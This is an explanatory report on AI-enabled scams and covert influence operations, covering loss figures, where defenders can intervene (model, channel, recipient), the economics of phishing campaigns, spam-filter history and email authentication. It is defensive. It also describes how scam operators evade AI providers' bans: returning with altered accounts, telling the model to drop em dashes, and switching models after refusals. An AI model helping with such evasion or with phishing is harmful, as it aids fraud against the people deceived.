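# Where to Stop AI-Enabled Fraud and Influence Operations: the Model, the Channel or the Recipient

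## How a scam or covert campaign reaches people, and where it can be stopped

A scam uses deception or manipulation to get money from someone. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change an audience's opinions or behaviour, for example by having government staff pose as ordinary citizens on social media. Neither needs AI. Swindlers used letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. But many of the people who run these schemes now use generative AI, software that produces text, voices, images or video on request. It helps them write and translate messages, invent personas and keep up conversations with many victims at once.

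Defenders can intervene while someone is producing the message, while it is being delivered, or after it arrives. Where they should focus depends on what they can see at each stage and on how attackers respond when blocked.

### How much people lose

Two US agencies publish the main official figures. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, lists 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, up from 2.6 million reports and a little over $12 billion in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists larger losses of $20.9 billion from just over a million complaints, up 26% from the losses in 2024. The FBI classes $17.7 billion of that as cyber-enabled fraud. Investment scams took $8.6 billion. Business email compromise,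 in which a criminal typically poses as a supplier or an executive to redirect a company's payment, took $3 billion. The two agencies' totals can't be added together because the FBI passes some of its complaints on to the FTC's database.

Most victims never report. The FTC (2025) adjusted its 2024 total for underreporting and produced estimates ranging from $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion. The high estimate assumes that the database holds 2% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. Those rates come from a study that matched consumer records in nine FTC cases against complaints. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the database. The low estimate assumes that everybody who lost $10,000 or more reported it. Better data may be slow to come. Bagdoyan (2026) noted in *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the office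 that audits federal agencies for Congress, that the government has neither a common definition of a scam nor a single estimate of how many there are.

The share that involves AI is even harder to measure. The FBI tagged 22,364 of its 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. The tag means only that the complaint mentions AI, so the figure misses victims who never realised that a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI sees a sign of this undercount in investment scams, where AI-tagged complaints account for $632 million out of more than $8 billion. That inference is shaky, since the same gap would appear if most of those scams used no AI. The tag can also overstate AI use, because a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme could receive it even if criminals ran the scheme entirely by hand.

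The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a higher figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion. It multiplies the FBI's $893 million by 7.1, the advocacy group's adjustment for unreported crime, which is based on a 2017 survey. The estimate therefore has every weakness of the tag behind the FBI's figure. Even a perfect tag would count all scams in which AI played some part, so the total could include losses that would have happened without AI.

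### One email and one post

In an invented case, a criminal wants a building firm to pay its timber supplier's next invoice into the wrong account. The criminal asks a chatbot for a short, courteous notice, in the supplier's usual style, saying that the supplier has changed banks. This step happens at the generator, meaning the AI model that produces the text, voice, image or video and the company that runs it. The company may have trained the model to decline such requests, or may later review the user's account and close it. But the request is hard to recognize as fraud because a real supplier's bookkeeper would type much the same thing.

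Next the criminal registers a web domain that differs by one letter from the supplier's and sends the email. The firm's email provider checks the sender, compares the message with known fraud, and delivers it, diverts it to the junk folder or drops it. The provider is part of the channel, which consists of the services that carry a message to people, such as email providers, phone networks, social platforms and advertising systems.

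An accounts clerk opens the email, updates the supplier's bank details and, a week later, approves a payment of $40,000. The target is the person or organisation that receives the message, along with their accounts, money and procedures. In this case, that means the clerk, the firm, its bank account and its rules for approving payments. The fraud can still be stopped at this stage. The clerk could call the supplier on the number already on file, or the firm could require a second person to approve any change of bank details. Even after the clerk approves the payment, the bank could hold it because the receiving account is new.

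Many scams take longer than this. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes the usual stages as a "ping", a "zing" and a "sting": cold contact, then strong emotion, then the request for money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case with all three. Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write paid social media ads for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men through keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which directed the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT pressed each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks" by bank transfer or digital wallet. After a final large payment, which the scammers called the "kill", they blocked him. The scammers' notes suggest they had hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of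 dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI closed the accounts, but the fraud had also passed through an advertising system, a messaging app and several payment services.

A covert political post follows a similar route but has a different aim. Suppose an operator asks a model for twenty short comments against a new port, each in the voice of a different local resident, and posts them from twenty fake accounts. The platform's ranking software determines how many people see each one. Most readers scroll past, but a few come away thinking the town opposes the port. No money moves and nobody files a complaint, so this last step is much harder to observe than a scam victim's payment.

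OpenAI banned a group of accounts linked to a Russian network called Rybar. The users generated batches of comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world. Across the operations it studied, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. OpenAI has an interest in concluding that its product was not the deciding factor, but comparing posts from the same batch holds the AI model constant, which makes this better evidence than most.

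The three places overlap. A phone that warns its owner of a suspicious call is part of both the channel and the target, since it is the last device to carry the call and also the owner's property. The Indonesian scam's receptionist chatbot both wrote and delivered messages. Potential victims also use the same models as scammers. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

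### Four stages of a campaign

The best-known account of how a scam or covert campaign reaches people is *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which predates most of the cases it applies to. It sets out what a propagandist needs to use a language model, an AI model that writes text. Someone must have built the model, the propagandist must have access to it and a way to spread its output, and the output must affect somebody. A defender might intervene at any of these four stages.

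| Stage | Example of a defence | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model construction | Governments control access to AI hardware | Generator |
| Model access | AI providers restrict how customers may use a model | Generator |
| Content dissemination | Platforms require proof that a real person is posting | Channel |
| Belief formation | Institutions teach media literacy | Target |

The first two stages both involve the generator, but restrictions on access work only while a company stands between the user and the model. They don't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. OpenAI, which took part in the research, expected propagandists to turn to such models even if companies kept the most advanced ones private.

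The fit is looser for the target. Goldstein and colleagues were writing about propaganda, so their pipeline ends at belief, but a scam also needs a payment. If the bank holds the transfer, the building firm may keep its money even though its clerk is entirely convinced. The target therefore covers more than belief formation. It also includes some measures the paper lists under dissemination, such as steps by organisations that rely on public input to reduce their exposure to misleading AI content, because those organisations are recipients.

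### The arithmetic of a campaign

A bulk scam loses people at every step, and multiplying the steps gives the number of victims:

Victims = messages sent × share delivered × share who respond × share who pay

The last term is the share of responders who go on to pay. The attacker's profit is then:

Profit = victims × average loss − messages sent × cost per message

In an example with invented numbers, a criminal sends 1,000,000 emails, and 20% of them (200,000) get past the filters. Of the recipients, 0.5% (1,000) respond, and 4% of those (40) pay. At an average loss of $2,000 per victim, the criminal takes in $80,000. Sending the emails costs one cent each, or $10,000 in all, which leaves a profit of $70,000.

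Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of victims. A filter that halves delivery, a warning that halves responses and a bank check that halves payments would each reduce 40 victims to 20 if the attacker did not adapt. But attackers often do adapt. When a defence blocks one tool, channel or victim, they may move to another, which is called displacement. They can undo a defence just as well by sending more of the same messages.

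| Invented scenario | Messages | Delivered | Respond | Victims | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | $70,000 |
| A better filter halves delivery | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | $30,000 |
| The criminal then sends twice as many | 2,000,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 40 | $60,000 |
| No new filter, but an AI developer bans the criminal, who switches to a weaker model | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.45% | 36 | $62,000 |

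When the criminal doubles the volume, the filter works as well as before, but the number of victims returns to 40. The defence's only effect is to cost the criminal $10,000. With the ban, the developer could fairly report that it had shut down a scammer's account, and four fewer people would lose money.

The formula makes displacement look easier than it is, though. Each email in the example brings in eight cents and costs one, so the criminal would have earned more by sending two million from the start. Something outside the formula must have kept the number down, perhaps the supply of addresses or of workers to answer the thousand people who reply. If that limit still holds, the criminal cannot double the volume to make up for the filter. The campaign would also lose money if delivery fell from 20% to below 2.5%, because each email would then bring in less than the one cent it costs.

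AI most directly changes the cost per message and the share of recipients who respond. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and to bring expensive tactics, such as personalised content, within reach. The same logic applies to spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a deceptive message to one recipient. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researching and writing such an email by hand costs $4. If 80% arrive, 5% of recipients respond and 4% of those pay $2,000, each email brings in an average of $3.20 and the attack loses money. If a model does the work for ten cents, the same attack makes a profit of $3.10 per email. Experiments are needed to show how much AI raises the response rate. One at a German university measured click rates, the share of recipients who click the link.

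More messages may also be delivered, because investigators often discover propaganda campaigns through copied and pasted text, and a model can word every message differently. Staffing also becomes less of a limit, since a scam worker with a chatbot can keep up more conversations, including in languages the worker does not speak. AI probably has less effect on the average loss, which depends on how much money the victim has and how much the bank lets through.

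The evidence that people banned from an AI model return or move to another one comes largely from the companies that ban them. OpenAI found that scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with some change in behaviour. Some told the model to leave out em dashes, which readers had come to take as a sign of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds that the company was increasingly encountering actors who seemed to use several AI models.

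In the most striking case, from the following February, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI gathered that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. This single case rests on the operator's own account. It is also weak evidence of how often refusals fail, because an operator who gave up after a refusal would have left no status reports to find.

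### Why a good detector mostly flags innocent people

A false positive is a legitimate request, message or payment that a defence blocks as malicious. When crime is rare, even a good detector can produce more false positives than correct flags. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to a chatbot is criminal, and a detector flags 95% of criminal requests and 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminal ones and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. About 91% of the 1,094 flagged requests would therefore be innocent.

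Catching more criminals hardly changes this, because a detector that caught all 100 would still flag the same 999 innocent requests. Flagging 0.1% of innocent requests instead of 1% helps a lot, since only about half of the flagged requests would then be innocent. Looking where crime is more common helps even more. If 1 in 10 requests is criminal, more than nine in ten of the original detector's flags are correct. This is a reason to wait for a second suspicious sign before acting, though not every defender can see one. Researchers disagree about whether a model can judge misuse from a request at all.

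### Four questions for comparing defences

OpenAI's summary of the Goldstein paper suggests judging a proposed defence by its technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact. For defences already put into practice, the questions can be more concrete.

Each defender sees a different part of the scam. The AI developer sees the request for a notice about new bank details, but not the lookalike domain the criminal sends it from. The email provider sees the domain, and perhaps that the same sender wrote to 3,000 other firms that morning, but cannot tell whether the timber supplier has really changed banks. The clerk can find that out with one phone call, but the call checks only that one invoice.

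Defences differ in how easily an attacker can avoid them. In the arithmetic above, there are 20 victims just after the filter improves and 40 once the criminal has adapted. A criminal who loses one chatbot may have another within minutes, but a popular social media account that took years to build is harder to replace.

Comparing defences requires knowing how much harm their errors do, as well as how often they occur. A model that refuses a harmless request wastes a few minutes of the user's time, whereas a bank that wrongly holds a payment may make a customer lose a house purchase. An error rate of 1% could therefore be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another.

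The party that pays for a defence is often not the one that benefits. An AI developer pays to review accounts, while the savings go to strangers and their banks. An advertising platform that turns away a fraudulent advertiser loses revenue. The American Bankers Association told the Senate in 2024, in testimony that Bagdoyan cites, that focusing on one step of the process will not stop the surge in scams and that a response should address everyone involved. The arithmetic gives that argument some support, but banks also have an obvious interest in spreading the cost.

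## Spam since the 1990s: filters, server shutdowns and payment processors

Email spam is the longest-running test of defence in the channel, and people often cite it as a problem that filters solved. *A Plan for Spam* (Paul Graham, 2002) defines spam as unsolicited automated email, which covers mass political mail as well as advertising. Defenders have filtered spam on arrival, cut off the servers that controlled the sending, and targeted the banks that took customers' payments, with very different results.

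### How a Bayesian filter works

Early filters followed hand-written rules, such as discarding any message that contained "Viagra". Graham found that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

A Bayesian filter learns from sorted examples which words point to spam. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built theirs on Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

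P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) / P(words)

The left side is the probability that a message is spam, given the words in it. The right side combines how often that set of words occurs in spam, what share of all mail is spam, and how often the set occurs in mail of any kind. Nobody can measure directly how often the set occurs in spam, because most messages contain a combination of words that has never occurred before. Sahami and colleagues therefore assumed that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word appears independently of the others. The filter can then multiply the frequencies of single words. The assumption is false ("credit" and "card" tend to appear together), which is why the method is called "naive Bayes", but the method works well enough to be useful.

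Graham's version is easier to follow by hand. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones from his own mail and gave each word a spam probability:

p = spam frequency / (spam frequency + 2 × legitimate frequency)

A word's frequency is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of messages. Graham doubled the frequency in legitimate mail to make false positives less likely. Suppose a word occurs 388 times in the spam and 6 times in the legitimate mail (invented counts). Its frequencies are 0.097 and 0.0015. Doubling the second gives 0.003, so p = 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.003) = 0.97.

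For a message with two informative words, the filter combines their probabilities like this:

P(spam) = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Graham's filter scored each message using the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 0.5. In his mail, "promotion" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "sorry" had 0.082. A short message with only those two informative words would score 0.0812 / (0.0812 + 0.0092), or about 0.898. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so the message would narrowly get through. If a word at 0.97 replaced "sorry", the score would be 0.9997.

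Graham's formula treats spam and legitimate mail as equally common. If 19 in every 20 messages are spam, a message with the same two words, "promotion" and "sorry", has about a 99.4% probability of being spam. A high share of spam makes it easier to flag accurately than the criminal chatbot requests in the earlier example, where only one request in 1,000 was criminal and most flags were wrong.

Sahami and colleagues set their filter to block a message only if it calculated at least a 99.9% probability that the message was junk, which treats losing one legitimate message as being as bad as letting 999 spam messages into the inbox. In their most realistic test, they trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year and ran it on the following week's mail. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded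 with a comment, and the other two were news stories the user did not much care about. On an earlier collection, the filter had caught 98.3% of junk with no false positives, but that collection came from saved folders, so it lacked many of the messages that people read once and delete.

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. The result came from one programmer's mail, which was full of programming terms that spam rarely contains, and Graham conceded in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that this mail might be unusually easy to filter.

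### Disguised words, user reports and sender reputation

Spammers responded to keyword filters with spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", according to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). That trick beats a fixed list of words but tends to backfire against a filter that keeps learning, because almost nobody writes "V1agra" in a legitimate email. Padding a message with random words does little, since neutral words are rarely among the fifteen the filter uses to score it. Words typical of the recipient's real mail are more likely to get spam through. One spam message reached Graham because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname. To do this deliberately, a spammer would need to know each recipient's vocabulary.

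A learning filter needs somebody to label new spam. Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each deletion would train that user's own filter. Large webmail providers later pooled such reports, so a complaint from one customer can keep the same campaign out of other customers' inboxes.

Sahami and colleagues also used about 20 features besides wording, such as the type of domain the sender used, whether the message had an attachment and whether it arrived at night. Together with some 35 telltale phrases, these raised the share of junk caught from 94.3% to 98.3% and removed the remaining false positives in that test. Sender reputation goes further, judging a message by the past behaviour of the machine or domain that sent it. Its simplest form is a blacklist of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. A receiving server can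 check the list and refuse the connection before reading the message. Domain reputation depends on knowing that the sender's domain is genuine, which the later standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC help verify.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

The CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in December 2003, banned false sender information and misleading subject lines in commercial email. It also required senders to give a postal address, offer a working way to opt out and honour opt-out requests within ten business days. The Act did not require consent before the first message, and it overrode most state spam laws, including a Californian one that would have required consent. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue under it, but ordinary recipients could not.

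The Act set a common standard for companies that wanted to stay within the law and gave recipients a way off the list. It may have helped filters too. Graham had already noticed that the boilerplate some state laws required was easy to recognise, and concluded that a law could reduce the spam people see even if spammers sent as much as before. Criminals who hid their identity had little reason to comply. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* reports that the email security company IronPort counted an average of 190 billion spam messages a day in October 2008, almost five years after the Act. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the law.

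### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Blacklists gave spammers a reason to send from other people's computers. By 2008 much of the world's spam came from botnets, networks of infected machines that criminals control through servers. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out how many people buy from spam.

Storm's ordinary "worker" machines collected their instructions through intermediate machines. The researchers infected eight of their own computers, which Storm then used as intermediaries, and changed the links in the instructions passing through. The workers sent the spam they would have sent anyway, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy returned an error when a visitor tried to check out, so the "sales" are attempted purchases. The pharmacy campaign's results over 26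 days were as follows.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or less than $8 per million messages. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million at the time, and the spammer would probably have had to share the revenue with the shop. At those rates, paying for delivery would have lost money unless it became about 20 times cheaper. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so did not pay the market price. They could observe roughly 1.5% of the botnet and, scaling up from that, estimated its pharmacy revenue at about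 $7,000 a day.

These figures are rough. With only 28 sales, chance could easily have moved the count to 20 or 40, and the researchers warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. Still, the margin looks thin enough for a modest extra cost to matter. Graham had made the same point six years earlier, noting that a filter that stops 95% of spam multiplies the cost of reaching a given audience by 20.

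To measure the defences, the researchers also added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox, fewer than 2 in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Of the workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half. Yet many smaller domains seemed to have no effective protection.

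### The McColo shutdown

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of several major botnets. On 11 November 2008, after a *Washington Post* investigation, its two internet providers cut it off. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) explains that six botnets lost contact with their control servers, so the infected machines stopped receiving instructions.

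Spam fell at once, but estimates of the drop varied widely. IronPort saw a 41% drop by the next day, and Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, gives 70%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* estimates that attempted deliveries fell by about 60% and cites other reports ranging from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists, attributed the low figures to companies that counted spam only after a blacklist had removed most of the botnet mail.

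Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support that explanation. Blacklisted mail fell by more than spam as a whole. Messages to non-existent addresses, which the provider could reject without examining them, dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. The shutdown mostly removed mail that was easy to block, so people with good filters would have noticed a smaller change in their inboxes than the headlines suggested.

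The drop in spam didn't last. Four days after the shutdown, McColo found another connection for a few hours, and its botnets started sending again. Its customers then moved elsewhere. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) shows that spam volume had returned to its old level by the second half of March, four months after the disconnection. In SC Magazine's *Spam back up to pre-McColo levels*, a Google manager said spam again made up 94 to 95% of all email.

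Spam recovered even faster after later shutdowns. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), it took less than a month to recover after the host 3FN was disconnected, and two days after Real Host was. Defenders then attacked the botnets directly, but spam in early 2010 was still 6% higher than a year before, apparently because spammers could rent or buy another botnet. Google was selling a filtering service, so it had an interest in describing spam as unstoppable, but the recovery after McColo is hard to dispute and is a clear case of displacement.

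### Following the money to the banks

If servers are easy to replace, defenders need a target that is hard to replace. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for one in *Click Trajectories* by tracing the whole business behind spam. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam and identified 45 operations selling medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software. Most spammers worked for these sellers on commission, typically 30 to 50% of each sale, while the sellers ran the shops and arranged payment and shipping.

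The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 were completed, and nearly all of the goods arrived. The payments went to only 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled over 95% of the trade when each seller is weighted by the amount of spam that advertised it. The researchers used this weighting because they could not see sales, and it assumes that each seller used the same banks for all its sites.

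Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains. The difference lay in how easily a seller could find another supplier:

| Resource | Cost or delay in replacing it |
| --- | --- |
| Domain name | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Infected computer | About a cent or less in Asia, 20 cents in Western countries |
| Account for taking card payments | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

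Over the four months after the study, many sellers changed banks, but nearly always within the same small group, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to blacklisted banks. With a few test purchases, investigators could update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts. But Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had often recovered from earlier setbacks.

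*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) returned to the role of payments, starting from the point that such advertising makes no economic sense without buyers. By then brand owners had begun using the researchers' test purchases to file complaints with Visa (Krebs on Security, 2012). The card networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the merchant's bank must contest it or stop the sales, or else face rising fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). According to a passage of the same report reproduced in Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*, most of the test purchases were traced to 12 banks, and the merchant accounts typically closed within a month of a complaint.

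Some sellers were badly hurt. Savage (2013) collected notices from the pirated-software trade after Microsoft began filing complaints in November 2011. In a notice on 20 November, a seller told advertisers that the bank had suddenly frozen its accounts and that it had to stop taking customers for a while. In another notice two days later, a seller announced that it was closing its commission programme while it looked for a new way to process payments. By January a leading affiliate wrote that the business was coming to an end. The sellers were writing to their own partners, so the notices are good evidence of disruption, but they don't show whether anyone received less spam.

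Because a complaint depends on a test purchase, rogue payment companies also began trying to screen out investigators. McCoy (2016) described systems that combined ordinary fraud checks with shared blacklists of suspected test buyers, while letting real customers' orders through. This form of displacement is more awkward for sellers than renting a new botnet, because they lose a sale whenever the screening wrongly rejects a customer.

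### Did filtering solve spam?

By 2008, filtering had come close to solving spam for Gmail users. If only 7 in 100,000 of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails reached the inbox, even a heavily targeted user would rarely see one. That is a far larger gain than either CAN-SPAM or the McColo shutdown produced. But the figure comes from test accounts and a single campaign, whose operators were not trying to write like the recipient's colleagues.

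A year later, spam was still more than nine-tenths of email by Google's count, so providers were paying to receive and discard most of what arrived. Spammers sent more of it, from machines they didn't pay for, although Graham had predicted that they would stop once filters were good enough to keep spam from working. The arithmetic in the previous section shows why sending more can make sense when an extra message costs almost nothing.

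Filters also block legitimate mail, and even a small error rate can affect many messages. The British provider in Clayton's study received between 1.1 and 1.6 million legitimate emails on most weekdays. At the error rate of 3 in 177 from Sahami and colleagues' one-week test, a filter would have blocked about 19,000 to 27,000 of them a day. A modern filter should do far better, but even one error in 1,000 would mean more than 1,000 lost messages a day. Graham saw that better filters make each mistake more dangerous, because people stop checking the junk folder. Blacklists can also block innocent senders. Kanich and colleagues found 19 infected machines behind a single internet address at an academic network in North Carolina, and blocking that address could have stopped mail from everyone else who shared it.

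Good filtering probably helped concentrate email in a few large companies. A provider with millions of mailboxes can notice the same campaign arriving in thousands of them and act on the first complaints, whereas a small organisation running its own server has much less evidence to work with. By 2010, Google's filtering service alone was handling more than 3 billion connections a day for 50,000 businesses. With email so concentrated, a legitimate sender with a poor reputation at one or two of these companies may be unable to reach much of its audience because of rules it cannot inspect.

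### What carries over to AI-written messages

Graham argued that filtering would work because spammers could get past a good filter only by making their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which would ruin the sales pitch. This holds up fairly well for spam selling pills and watches, but not for the fake notice from the timber supplier, which needs no sales pitch and works because it resembles ordinary mail. Language models make such messages easy to write, and in the German university experiment described later, a filter missed AI-written phishing.

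Blacklists can still catch bulk senders even if a model words every message differently. In 2008, the Storm botnet varied its emails more crudely, filling templates from lists of words so that no two were identical, and blacklists still caught most of its machines. A campaign of a million AI-written emails needs machines to send them and usually a website to link to, and both acquire a bad reputation. A single email from a new domain or a hijacked account may not give its sender one.

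Thin margins protected people from pharmacy spam, which earned less than $8 per million messages, but nothing similar protects them from spear phishing. In the invented example from the previous section, each AI-written email cost ten cents and brought in $3.20 on average. A filter that stopped 95% of the emails now arriving would cut the average revenue to 16 cents per email sent, and the attack would still make money. A limited supply of suitable victims and the difficulty of getting paid are more likely to constrain such an attack. Complaints to Visa do little to make getting paid harder, because the criminal asks for a bank transfer and doesn't need a merchant account.

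User reports become less useful as messages become more convincing. Most people recognise a Viagra advertisement as spam and can report it within seconds, in time to protect others who are about to receive it. A clerk who believes an email saying that a supplier has changed banks has no reason to report it until the real supplier asks about the missing payment. By then the criminal may have abandoned the domain, and reporting that email will do little to stop the next one.

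## Proving who sent it: email authentication and signed phone calls

If a criminal can put a bank's domain on an email, a filter that relies on reputation judges the email by the bank's good record, and the customer sees a familiar address. Sender authentication proves that a message or call comes from the domain or number it shows. It has been available for email for more than a decade, though many senders were slow to adopt it, and American phone companies have had to sign calls since 2021. Both systems make it harder to fake a domain or number. It is less clear how much fraud they prevent, because many criminals don't need to use someone else's domain or number.

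### One forged bank email, three checks

*Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, explains that the original email system had no way to check who sent a message. Each email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers report failed deliveries to the return address, which readers rarely see. Readers see the other address in the From line. The sender can put anything in either.

Suppose a criminal wants to send an email that seems to come from Northgate, an invented bank with the domain northgate.example. The criminal first tries putting the bank's domain in both places.

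SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that sent the email. Northgate publishes a list of the internet addresses allowed to send its mail, and keeps it in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address. The address of the criminal's machine isn't on it, so the email fails the check.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. Northgate's servers sign outgoing mail with a private key, and the bank publishes the matching public key in the same directory. The receiving server can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. Without Northgate's private key, the criminal can't produce a valid signature for the bank.

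For a second attempt, the criminal registers parcels.example, lists the sending machine as approved for that domain, and signs the email with the domain's key. The return address now contains parcels.example, while the From line still shows Northgate. SPF passes because the machine is on the domain's approved list, and DKIM passes because the signature is valid for the domain. Neither check compares parcels.example with the domain in the From line.

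DMARC adds that comparison, which is called alignment. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), requires the domain in the From line to match at least one domain that has passed SPF or DKIM. Under "relaxed" alignment, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, the two domains only have to belong to the same organisation, so mail.northgate.example would match northgate.example. "Strict" alignment requires them to be identical, and the criminal's domain fails under both.

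| Check | What the receiving server compares | Second forgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPF | The sending machine with the list for the return address's domain | Pass |
| DKIM | The signature with the signing domain's public key | Pass |
| DMARC | The domains that passed with the domain in the From line | Fail |

The receiver then handles the email partly according to the policy Northgate has published. With a policy of "none", the bank expresses no preference, so the forgery may reach the inbox unless another filter stops it. With "quarantine", the bank asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the junk folder. With "reject", it asks them to refuse the message. Receivers don't have to comply, and many consider the authentication result along with other evidence when deciding how to filter a message.

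A bank might choose "none" because legitimate mail can also fail. If a customer's old university account forwards everything to Gmail, SPF fails because the university's server isn't on Northgate's list. If the university also adds a footer to each message, the DKIM signature may no longer match. Large organisations sometimes forget that an outside firm sends their newsletters or invoices, and that mail may fail too. A domain owner can start with "none", ask receivers for regular reports on mail that uses its domain, and fix whatever is failing before moving to a stricter policy.

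### From voluntary adoption to bulk-sender rules

For years, email authentication was optional for both senders and receivers. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested 35 email providers and found that 16 checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC, 15 checked SPF or DKIM but not DMARC, and 4 checked nothing. If a bank had published a DMARC policy asking providers to reject mail that failed authentication, 19 of the 35 would have ignored it.

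Senders also had a weak incentive to adopt authentication. A company that sets it up does the work and risks losing some of its own mail, while most of the benefit goes to the people whom criminals would otherwise have deceived by impersonating it. Receivers couldn't make senders adopt it by refusing all mail that failed. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, studied mail delivered to thousands of organisations that used the security company Barracuda. In January 2020, only 30.0% of the messages not classed as phishing passed DMARC, so a provider that insisted on a pass would have rejected the other 70%.

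The largest mailbox providers eventually gave senders a stronger reason to authenticate their mail. In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication on incoming mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. The same announcement, made with Yahoo's support, set stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender that reaches that number once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

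Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From line, and publish a DMARC policy, though a policy of "none" is enough. Marketing mail also needs a one-click way to unsubscribe, and the share of messages that users report as spam should stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a blog post by the security company Valimail, reports that 2.5 million domains newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

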